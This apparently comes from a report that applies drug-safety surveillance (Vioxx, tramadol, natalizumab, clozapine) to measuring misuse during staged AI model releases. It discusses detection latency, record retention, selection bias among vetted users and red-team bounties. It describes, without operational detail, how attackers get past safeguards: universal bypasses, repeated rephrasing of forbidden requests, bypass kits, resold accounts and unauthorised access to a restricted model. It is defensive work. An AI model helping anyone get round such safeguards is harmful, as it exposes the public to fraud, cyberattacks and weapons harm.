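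Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective.

A longer trial, APPROVe, did compare rofecoxib with a placebo. It enrolled 2,586 people with a history of bowel growths, and Merck planned to treat them for three years. In the main analysis, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug in September 2004.

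The first published analysis of APPROVe stated that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If so, shorter trials could not have revealed it. But in 2006 the journal corrected the paper and removed this claim, because the researchers had misdescribed the statistical test behind it. The analysis had also left out events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. A later follow-up included those events, and its results were consistent with a risk that began early and lasted about a year after treatment ended.

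The earlier trials might also have revealed more if Merck had combined them. In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with about 20,000 patients. They found that the data available by June 2001 showed 35% more cardiovascular events and deaths with rofecoxib than with placebo, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The evidence was stronger by April 2002, more than two years before Merck withdrew the drug.

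A developer could make similar mistakes. Someone may get working malware on day 10, close the account on day 12 and attack a company on day 60. A developer that stops following accounts when they close will miss this attack, much as the APPROVe analysis missed late heart attacks. The developer should choose one cut-off date for all types of harm before the stage begins and keep looking for harms from closed and banned accounts.

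### Tramadol and deliberate abuse

Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, is a closer parallel to AI misuse because the harm came from deliberate abuse. The FDA approved it in 1995 without making it a controlled substance. In return, the manufacturer had to fund an independent committee that would monitor abuse and could recommend controls if abuse became common.

The committee collected spontaneous reports and also regularly questioned specialists who studied or treated addiction. It calculated a rate by dividing the number of cases by the estimated number of patients. The rate peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients during the first 18 months, apparently because people were experimenting with a new drug, and then fell below one per 100,000. About 97% of the cases involved people with a history of substance abuse. A later analysis found no lasting increase up to 2004, although cheaper generic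 versions had arrived in 2002.

In August 2014 the US government nevertheless made tramadol a controlled substance. Emergency departments had handled an estimated 6,255 visits for tramadol misuse or abuse in 2005 and 21,649 in 2011.

Part of this increase came from more people taking the drug. If prescriptions doubled between 2005 and 2011, for example, visits per prescription would have risen by about 73%, not 246%. Doctors were also looking for alternatives to more tightly controlled opioids, so the kinds of patients who received tramadol may have changed.

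The committee may also have missed much of the early abuse, because addiction specialists seldom meet people who take extra tablets from a legitimate prescription. In a separate study, researchers interviewed 11,352 people with chronic pain over 12 months. Of those prescribed tramadol, 2.7% met the study's criteria for abuse at least once, more than 1,000 times the rate in the committee's reports. But the criteria probably produced many false positives, since 2.5% of patients prescribed ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers, which people rarely abuse, also met them. For hydrocodone, a stronger opioid, the figure was 4.9%.

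Regulators consider a drug's potential for abuse compared with other drugs, including its pharmacology, and do not apply a fixed limit on cases per patient. The change in legal status therefore also does not prove that the rate of abuse had risen.

Latency in the sense of *F*(*t*) probably explains little of the change, because by 2004 the first patients had had nine years to abuse the drug. More use, different users and incomplete monitoring are better explanations, though the data cannot separate their effects. Correcting for *F* accounts for cases that are already developing but have not yet appeared, but it cannot predict what later users will do after the price falls or a better alternative disappears.

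An AI developer can correctly measure a low rate of misuse in the first two years, and that rate can still be a poor forecast for the tenth. A fall in misuse after the first few months may only show that curious users have lost interest.

### How long known AI misuse operations lasted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rarely gives both a start date and the date of the ban, so most of the timings below cover only part of an operation.

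| Operation | Known timing |
|---|---|
| Data-theft gang | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks; one break-in took only hours from first access to bulk theft |
| Activist hacking European political organisations | Used stolen API keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminal group attacking AI companies | Attacked about 30 companies in about four days |
| Fraudulent dating apps | Reached at least 25,000 people in a two-week window |
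| Network of fake news sites | Registered its web addresses over ten weeks in mid-2025 and published near-identical articles in September |
| Research on bird flu in mammals | Continued for several weeks and was still at a very early stage |
| Autonomous drone swarm | Opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May 2026 |

The hackers moved fastest. A 90-day stage could cover an entire operation like theirs, including the preparation, but victims might still need months to trace the attack to a model.

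Fraud can take much longer to discover than to carry out. The dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people while telling customers that everyone on the service was human. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and that the deception was not visible in any single conversation. Customers who suspected nothing would have had no reason to complain.

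Influence campaigns can also finish before anyone stops them. One user, a supplier to Russian state media, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The operations in the report ended in December at the earliest, so Anthropic must have acted at least two months after the vote.

Weapons work was slower. The drone developers had nine accounts, eight of which they used only for ordinary freelance work. A 90-day stage that began in January 2026 would have recorded them all as harmless. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. A developer can learn about events in the outside world from such conversations, but these revealed an unfinished programme rather than a completed attack. The bird-flu project was even further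 from causing harm, and Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended any.

An estimate of *F* based on operations like these can be biased, because the operations the developer has not yet found are missing from the list and are often the slow ones. Suppose that 100 operations begin every month, and that half surface after one month and half after seven. A report on the model's first six months would include only the fast half, and every recorded delay would be one month. The developer might conclude that 90 days was ample, although half of the operations take seven months to surface. It can reduce this bias by using only accounts that joined long enough ago for slow cases to have surfaced.

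A banned user who returns should also keep their original start date. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. Treating the new accounts as new users would understate how long the operation had been running.

### What 30 days of records can reconstruct

Someone who complains about a fraud after two months can help the developer only if the relevant records still exist. For businesses that use its models through the API, Anthropic usually deletes prompts and answers within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* If its classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its Usage Policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

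In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention, under which it keeps no conversations, for its most capable models and required records to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Investigators need to see these requests together to recognize the persistence, because each one alone may look like an isolated mistake. A month of records also lets them connect accounts and see what a user did before a flagged request. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

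But a month is shorter than many of the delays above. If an operation lasts 90 days and a classifier first flags it on the last day, investigators can read only the final 30 days. They have lost the period when the user learned to get past the safeguards, and perhaps the evidence of earlier victims.

The loss can be greater when the first warning comes from a victim. Suppose half of all complaints arrive within 60 days of the harmful output, and half of those remaining arrive in each 60 days after that.

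| Records kept for | Complaints that arrive before deletion |
|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 29% |
| 90 days | 65% |
| 180 days | 88% |

If the developer keeps records for only 30 days, it cannot match 71% of these complaints to a conversation unless a classifier flagged the conversation at the time. Delaying the launch decision does not help because those records are already gone, so deletion lowers *s* rather than *F*.

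Keeping records can also make a model harder for some organisations to use. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that privacy rules had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity. Warnings will go to the customer, whose own staff will investigate.

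This arrangement should work well against stolen API keys, since the customer is a victim and wants to stop the thief. It is less reliable if the customer is involved in the misuse, or if an embarrassed company deals with an employee privately. The developer might then never count the case.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the general-access Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready, so some conversations cannot be reviewed later. The service for virologists had used a zero-retention service to hide its customers' questions.

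During a staged release, a developer can make longer retention of records a condition of access. To trace harms that surface up to 90 days after a 90-day stage ends, it needs to keep records from the first day for 180 days. Where customers cannot accept this, the developer can at least keep dates, classifier scores and links between accounts. These would show which account to investigate, but not the model's responses.

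### Setting the length of a stage

After the last users join, a stage should continue long enough for most cases of the slowest harm it is meant to test to have surfaced. Suppose this harm is fraud, and 80% of detectable frauds surface within 200 days. If the developer takes 60 days to admit everyone, it should wait until day 260 before it decides.

Few developers will wait that long. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only weeks. A developer can partly make up for a short stage by admitting more people. The table shows how many accounts the developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fraud if the true rate is one in 5,000, everyone joins on the first day, and the developer eventually detects 40% of frauds.

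| Length of stage | Share surfaced | Accounts needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 15% | 250,000 |
| 60 days | 35% | 107,000 |
| 90 days | 50% | 75,000 |
| 120 days | 60% | 63,000 |
| 200 days | 80% | 47,000 |

A one-month stage needs more than five times as many accounts as a 200-day stage, and those extra accounts can also do harm. The developer also has to know *F* at 30 days fairly precisely. If only 5% of frauds surface by then instead of 15%, the developer needs 750,000 accounts.

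Adding accounts does not help if the harm never surfaces during the stage. In the weapon example, the attack becomes known after about 22 months, so *F* is zero on day 90 and the formula gives no upper limit.

For harms that appear late, the developer can count an earlier event, such as the model giving usable weapons advice to someone who appears to want a weapon. This event may occur in the first month, and a classifier can flag it the same day. The developer still has to estimate how often such advice leads to an attack, and it may have no data for that. The developer can also use evidence of misuse from an older model that has been in use for several years, as long as it allows for the new model's greater abilities.

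After the wider release, a developer can keep the first users' records and continue looking for harms from their accounts for another year or two. If a slow harm appears among them, the developer will know how many people had access and for how long, which is harder to establish once millions have joined. But by then the public may also have been using the model for a year or two. If the harm could be catastrophic, the developer should keep the relevant abilities restricted until it has other evidence that its safeguards work, such as tests by people paid to break them.

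## Whom the early stage leaves out

If all 20,000 accounts have access for the full 90 days, the upper limit on the rate of misuse is one case in 200 accounts. That limit applies to people like those the developer admitted. If the developer vetted its first users, the public will include many people it would have turned away.

### Patients whom drug trials exclude

Drug trials often exclude people who are old, pregnant or very ill. In 1999 the RALES trial found that the drug spironolactone cut deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30%. Spironolactone can also raise blood potassium, which can stop the heart, so the researchers excluded people whose kidneys worked poorly or whose potassium was already high. Only 2% of the patients who took the drug developed seriously high potassium, compared with 1% on the placebo.

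Doctors then prescribed the drug to older and sicker patients. In 2004 David Juurlink and colleagues reported that hospital admissions for high potassium among elderly heart-failure patients in Ontario had risen from 2.4 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001. In Tayside, a region of Scotland, prescriptions also rose sharply but these admissions did not, probably because doctors there tested patients' blood more carefully.

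Unlike researchers, who exclude frail patients from a trial for the patients' own safety, a developer excludes likely misusers from a limited release to protect everyone else. But those misusers are the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to predict.

### The selection factor

Let *k* stand for the selection factor, the ratio of the admitted users' misuse rate to the public's. Suppose that misusers are a fifth as likely as other people to apply for early access and a fifth as likely to pass the checks. Half of those who get in then behave themselves, because the developer knows who they are. In that case

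*k* = 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/50

If the public would misuse the model at a rate *p*, admitted users misuse it at a rate of *p* × *k*. The upper limit on the public rate is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/(*N* × *s* × *F* × *k*)

where *N* is still the number of accounts, *s* the detection sensitivity and *F* the share of detectable cases that have surfaced. With *k* at 1/50, the limit of one case in 200 accounts becomes one in four. A quiet stage would be consistent with 25 million cases among 100 million users, so it rules out almost nothing. The 20,000 vetted accounts provide about as much evidence as 12 ordinary members of the public whose every case came to light at once.

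The table shows how the limit changes with *k*. The descriptions of the users are only illustrations.

| Selection factor | Possible first users | Upper limit on the public rate | Possible cases among 100 million users |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Volunteers who like to test limits | 1 in 400 | 250,000 |
| 1 | A random sample of the public | 1 in 200 | 500,000 |
| 1/5 | Customers who have proved their identity | 1 in 40 | 2.5 million |
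| 1/50 | Vetted staff of selected organisations | 1 in 4 | 25 million |
| 1/200 or less | A few trusted security teams | None | Up to 100 million |

To get back to a limit of one in 200 with *k* at 1/50, the developer would need a million vetted accounts.

A group of users can also have a different *k* for each kind of harm. Hospital security staff are very unlikely to run romance scams, but they know more than most people about breaking into a hospital's network. Their *k* could be close to zero for romance scams and above 1 for insider sabotage.

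### Why the stage cannot reveal its own selection factor

A stage measures only the product of *p* and *k*. Suppose a developer corrects for missed and late cases and estimates that its 20,000 users produced four cases, or one per 5,000 users. The same data would fit a public rate of one in 5,000 if *k* is 1, or one in 100 if *k* is 1/50. Admitting more users of the same kind would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

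An estimate of *k* has to come from somewhere else, such as an older model that both groups already use. Suppose that one in 2,000 ordinary accounts misused the older model, and that none of the vetted users' 20,000 accounts did. By the rule of three, the vetted users' rate was below one in 6,700, so *k* was below 0.3. But a record with no cases is compatible with any *k* down to zero, and the developer needs to know how small *k* could be, because a smaller *k* means a higher limit on public misuse.

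The developer could get a better estimate from a more common kind of misuse, such as spam, if the vetted users had committed enough of it to measure. But the developer would then have to assume that vetting screens out spammers and hackers equally well. People who never found the older model worth misusing may also want to misuse a more capable one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company launched the programme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later put the initial total at roughly 50.

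Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

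The limited release was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Partners could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so any public release would involve a different model, such as the later Fable 5. It planned to refine new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Some outsiders doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* concedes that the caution may be justified but calls it partly a publicity stunt and compares it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

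The programme produced much evidence about what the model could do. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved such a rating.

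Anthropic also learned that flaws were repaired much more slowly than they were found. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches, since it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw.

The update contains no count of misuse, and a count of zero would have revealed little. If none of the first 50 organisations had misused the model, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the misuse rate among such organisations at 6%, even if Anthropic noticed every case immediately. With *k* at 1/50, that result would set no upper limit on the public rate. With the same *k*, zero cases among 200 organisations would put the upper limit on the public rate at 75%.

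Misuse by a partner's employee would also be hard to recognise, because someone who meant to sell an exploit would make the same requests as a colleague who meant to fix the flaw. The programme could not test the safeguards that the public would face. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a model like this.

### Users whom nobody admitted

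People outside the partner organizations also used Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

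According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the incident affected its own systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes the programme as managing the risk of misuse by restricting access to secure partner and vendor environments.

Even the authorised users were hard to count. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people inside the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded from the leak that China must already have the model, but a group of hobbyists gaining access is weak evidence for that.

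Intruders can change the risk of a stage out of proportion to their number, because they have already shown that they will break rules. Suppose that 100 intruders join the 20,000 vetted users and misuse the model at 20 times the public rate. If *k* is 1/50, the vetted users would produce as many cases as 400 members of the public, and the intruders would produce as many as 2,000 members of the public. But a developer that does not know about the intruders may never connect their misuse to the model, and its case count could stay at zero.

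### Trusted Access for Cyber and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February and gave users more freedom to do security work if they proved who they were. In April OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A smaller group of vetted organisations and researchers could use GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

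The programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for its lower tier, but the higher tier, where the most capable models refuse fewer requests, is normally open only to organisations. OpenAI forbids members to resell or share their access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Lighter checks on a larger group probably mean a higher *k* than in Project Glasswing, so a quiet period would be somewhat better evidence about the public. But the trusted users also get a more permissive product. Suppose they are a tenth as likely as the public to attempt misuse, but their attempts succeed ten times as often because the model refuses less. Their rate of harmful outputs would then equal the public's, and the developer could not distinguish this from a case with neither difference. OpenAI also warns that it may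 see less of what users do when they reach its models through another company's platform, which would lower detection sensitivity.

Google moved much faster with Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, reports that Google first offered it to selected cyber defenders and planned to add others through the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners. Fairwind's rules allow only internal security teams to use the models and forbid partners to pass on their access. On 10 November, 13 days after the first announcement, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

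A stage that short could not reveal much about public misuse even if it were far larger. Suppose that all 650 partners had received Carbon on the first day, with 20 accounts each, and that 5% of detectable cases surface within 13 days. With a sensitivity of 6%, the 13,000 accounts would be equivalent to 39 fully followed accounts, which, with *k* at 1/50, would be equivalent to less than one member of the public.

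The stage also gave maintainers only a short head start. Anthropic found that they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered.

### How misuse changes with scale

Even a perfectly representative first group could give a misleading rate, because people's opportunities for misuse depend on how many others have the model.

One reason is that techniques spread. Suppose that each account has a one-in-a-million chance of finding and publishing a general bypass within 90 days, and that one account in 1,000 will use a published bypass to cause harm. With 20,000 accounts, the chance that anyone publishes a bypass is 2%, so the average rate of misuse is about one case in 50,000 accounts. With 100 million accounts, someone is almost certain to publish one, and the rate approaches one in 1,000, a fiftyfold increase even though the users are no different. This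 increase is in addition to any correction for *k*.

A larger audience also makes it profitable to specialise in helping others misuse the model. Suppose a kit for bypassing the safeguards takes $50,000 of skilled work to build, and one user in 1,000 would pay $100 for it. At a stage with 20,000 users, sales would be only $2,000, so nobody builds the kit. At 500,000 users, sales would cover the cost, and at 100 million they would reach $10 million. Misuse could therefore stay low through several stages and then jump.

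Resellers face similar costs when they set up pools of accounts and find customers. A service like Poison Claude, with hundreds of users, would have little to sell while a model was available only to a few monitored organisations. After a general release, a reseller can open accounts as an ordinary customer and sell access to people the developer has banned.

Attackers also need time to build a new model into their tools. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes such a shift during 2026. Attackers had mostly asked chatbots for research and help with problems, but began to let AI agents run several stages of an attack. A developer that had measured misuse only through suspicious questions would have had a poor basis for predicting this change.

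A wider release does not always increase the rate of misuse per account. Early users may be unusually curious, as they apparently were with tramadol, and later ones may be mostly office workers who never look for a way around the safeguards. As the number of users grows, the developer also sees more attacks and can train its classifiers on them. Attackers may also prefer a competitor's product. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, misuse of Anthropic's models could fall while the total harm from AI rose.

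### Red teams as substitutes for the missing attackers

A developer might reply that it can pay people to act like the misusers its vetting keeps out. It could use a red team, a group that tries to break a system's safeguards with the owner's permission, or a bug bounty, which offers a reward to outsiders who succeed. Neither depends on *k*, because the developer does not have to wait for real misusers.

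Anthropic tried this with classifiers designed to stop its models from helping people make weapons. It invited outsiders to look for a universal bypass, a single method that would get answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal bypass.

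The tests are not strictly comparable, because the newer version refused far fewer harmless requests. But the results do not conflict. If one person in 339 can find a universal bypass, there is a 58% chance that nobody in a group of 183 will find one. Applying the rule of three would have shown this risk, because when none of 183 people succeed, it gives an upper limit of 1.6% on each person's chance of success.

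Tests like these measure whether people can break the safeguards and how much effort it takes, but not how many people will try after a public release. The table applies the same success rate, one in 339, to 100 million users.

| Share of users who make a serious attempt | People who try | People who find a universal bypass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
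| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 300 |

The red team's result is the same in every row, but the expected number of successes differs by a factor of 1,000. The result is even less useful for estimating how many people would copy a published bypass. Red teams mostly reduce uncertainty about attackers' chance of success, but Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed more about the number of attackers.

The testers are also a selected group who have agreed to the developer's rules and are rewarded for reporting a bypass. A criminal may earn more by using or selling one, and may keep looking for months after a bounty has closed. Testers stop once they have the forbidden answer, so they cannot show whether a real attacker could use it.

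How much the missing users matter depends on the harm. If testers repeatedly get usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer has enough reason to delay, however few people would try to build one. With fraud, some attempts will get past almost any safeguard, and the damage depends mainly on how many people try. To estimate that number, the developer can start from the number of attempts its classifiers block on its current public models, but it will have to guess how many more a better model would attract.

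## Designs that get more evidence from few users

A developer can lower its upper limit on public misuse, 3/(*N* × *s* × *F* × *k*), by admitting more accounts (*N*), but each extra account is another chance for harm. It can instead raise the detection sensitivity (*s*), the share of cases surfaced (*F*) or the selection factor (*k*). Because these factors multiply, raising the sensitivity from 6% to 60% lowers the limit as much as admitting ten times as many accounts. Drug-safety researchers have several study designs for getting more evidence from each patient.

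### Natalizumab and the registry tied to access

A registry records everyone who receives a drug and follows them at set times. In the strictest kind, nobody gets the drug without joining.

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later the manufacturer withdrew it because three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that is usually fatal or severely disabling. Investigators re-examined the roughly 3,100 trial patients and found no further cases, which put the risk at about one in 1,000 after an average of 18 months' treatment.

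In June 2006 the FDA let the drug return to the market. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* acknowledged that nobody knew who would get PML or whether longer treatment raised the risk. The agency's advisers had therefore recommended mandatory registration, partly to find out why the infection occurred.

The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* describes the resulting programme, called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol. Before every infusion, staff completed a checklist with the patient and sent it to the manufacturer within a day. Doctors examined patients after three months, after six months and every six months after that. They also filed a report every six months and had to reauthorise the treatment each time. The manufacturer tried to follow patients for six months after they stopped treatment, and had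 to report each confirmed case of PML to the FDA within 15 days.

Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, pointed out that the programme gave the agency counts of both cases and patients. *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML* adds that other parts of the world also required close monitoring, so doctors probably missed few cases.

By February 2011, 102 of the 82,732 patients treated with natalizumab worldwide had developed PML. The FDA's *Safety update on Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2011) estimated the risk at 0.3 per 1,000 patients during the first 24 monthly infusions and 1.5 per 1,000 during the next 12. It also identified earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system as a risk factor. At the lower rate, a group of 5,000 new patients would have had a 22% chance of having no cases in two years.

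A blood test then separated patients further. It detects antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML, and so shows who has been exposed to the virus. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) gave these estimates for patients who tested positive:

| Months of treatment | PML cases per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | PML cases per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
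|---|---:|---:|
| 1–24 | Under 1 | 2 |
| 25–48 | 4 | 11 |

*Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012) reports on 54 patients whose blood was sampled before they were diagnosed with PML. All 54 had antibodies to the JC virus, compared with about 55% of multiple sclerosis patients on natalizumab. If the antibodies were unrelated to PML, the chance of all 54 testing positive would be about one in 100 trillion. Among patients who tested negative, the risk of PML was at most about 0.09 per 1,000.

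The findings in the 2012 study came from clinical trials, a Swedish registry and stored blood, as well as the American registry. A registry can sort patients only by the information someone recorded or the samples someone kept, and nobody knew in 2006 that antibodies would matter so much.

The average risk also kept rising as patients stayed on the drug. Between February 2011 and January 2012, the number of people ever treated grew by 17%, while the number of cases almost doubled. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, put the worldwide average risk at 3.43 per 1,000 by February 2024.

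TOUCH also had gaps. Avasarala (2016), in *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, complained that the six-monthly form asked for a patient's antibody status but did not require the doctor to order the test. Outside researchers also could not examine the individual cases, which numbered 635 by March 2016. The program's restrictions are still in force. According to the FDA's *BLA 761322/S-008 Supplement Approval*, the agency changed the reporting dates for a competing version of the drug in July 2026 so that it could count PML cases accurately across all natalizumab products. A developer that sells one model through several cloud platforms would likewise need a combined count to measure misuse accurately.

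For an AI model, the developer could make every account expire after 30 days unless a named manager confirms who used it, for what purpose, and whether anyone lost a key or behaved suspiciously. It could repeat the questions six months after access ends. The confirmations would mainly raise *s*, and the later questions would raise *F*. If sensitivity rose from 6% to 40%, the limit for the 20,000-account stage would improve from one case in 200 accounts to one in 1,300, before any correction for vetting.

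The main weakness is that a misuser will lie on the form, whereas a patient has no reason to hide a brain infection. Honest managers may also know little about how their organisation uses AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they were using.

### The clozapine registry

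Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that does not respond to other treatment. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Soon after Finnish doctors began using it in the 1970s, 17 or 18 patients (accounts differ) developed this condition and eight died. The manufacturer therefore set up a system of weekly blood tests when the FDA approved the drug in 1989, as *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* describes.

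In 2015 the FDA merged six such programmes into one. Patients needed a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Doctors reported the results, and pharmacists were supposed to check for authorisation before handing over the drug. The registry eventually included more than 149,000 patients.

The clozapine safety program could not provide a reliable count of severe neutropenia, the harm it existed to prevent. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) explains that a new reporting system, introduced in November 2021, required counts in cells per microlitre. Some staff entered thousands of cells instead, so they recorded a healthy count of 8,000 as 8, which indicates severe neutropenia. The next report listed 5,467 patients with severe neutropenia, whereas earlier reports had each listed between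 94 and 241.

The mistakes spread to FAERS, the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. By August 2024 the manufacturers had corrected or withdrawn 380 reports. The FDA then found 2,512 more that were probably false, because they gave a count below 10 but mentioned no complications or no appropriate change in treatment.

Doctors submitted 2.8 million patient forms under the new system. They indicated harm from neutropenia for 319 patients in one reporting period and 390 in the next, but the registry had outcome information for only seven of them.

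The registry's data also overstated compliance with the testing schedule. From April 2022, more than 90% of patients with a form had the expected number of test results. But technical problems had led the FDA to let pharmacies dispense clozapine without the required checks, so many patients had no form. In insurance and health records, which included such patients, new users had a median of 3.1 tests a month in one study and 2.1 in another, instead of about four. No more than 10% of treatment periods followed the schedule perfectly.

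The FDA used other data to estimate the risk itself. A study of US veterans found that 0.4% of clozapine patients developed severe neutropenia within a year, compared with 1.3% on the original 1989 label. Deaths were rare. The agency did not conclude that the risk had fallen for everyone, since veterans may differ from other patients.

The paperwork kept some people from getting the drug. The FDA (2024) reported in a correction to its briefing that 64,208 patients had gained access through exceptions to the rules. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the requirements, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*. The FDA (2025) ended the programme on 13 June 2025 because it judged that warnings on the label were now enough, though it still recommends the blood tests.

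Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, found that the average monthly rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 per 10,000 patients before the REMS registry ended to 15.0 afterward. The average number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 a month to 140, but the rate rose because the number of people at risk in the database fell by a larger proportion. This makes it hard to tell how much the end of the registry changed prescribing.

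A developer that ties access to a registry should test its forms before launch, reject impossible entries and check the results against its own logs. It should also decide when the requirement will end. A burdensome registry drives away small organisations and casual users, so *k* may fall while *s* rises.

### Asking about every early patient

Prescription-event monitoring gathers information on a new drug's first users without restricting who can take it. From the early 1980s, the Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton used it to study new medicines in England. Pharmacists already sent prescriptions to a central office for payment, and the office told the unit which patients had received the drug. Some months later, the unit sent each patient's family doctor a green form. Each study usually aimed to cover about 10,000 patients.

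The form was for reporting every significant health event since treatment began, whether or not the doctor suspected the drug. Even a broken leg counted, because the drug might have made the patient dizzy. This avoided one of the main causes of underreporting, a doctor's uncertainty about whether the drug was to blame.

Prescription-event monitoring mainly improves sensitivity, *s*. If doctors return 55% of 10,000 forms and know about every serious event, the upper limit on the rate of a harm that appears on none of them is about one in 1,800. With spontaneous reports at 6% sensitivity, the limit would be one in 200. The design's main weakness is that doctors typically returned little more than half the forms, and the missing forms might include those for patients who had died or moved away. The forms also contained little information about treatment in hospital.

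Close follow-up of a small group can also miss unusual harms. In the glaucoma study by Contreras-Salinas and colleagues, the telephone calls revealed 11 kinds of reaction, all mild, while the spontaneous reports covered 36 kinds and included two severe reactions. So a developer that closely reviews a few hundred accounts still needs a way for everyone else to report problems.

### Reviewing a random sample of accounts

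The AI version of the green form is a review of accounts that the developer picks at random, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. Reviewers read each account's whole history, which can reveal an operation that someone has split into innocent-looking tasks. They should not know which accounts the classifiers flagged.

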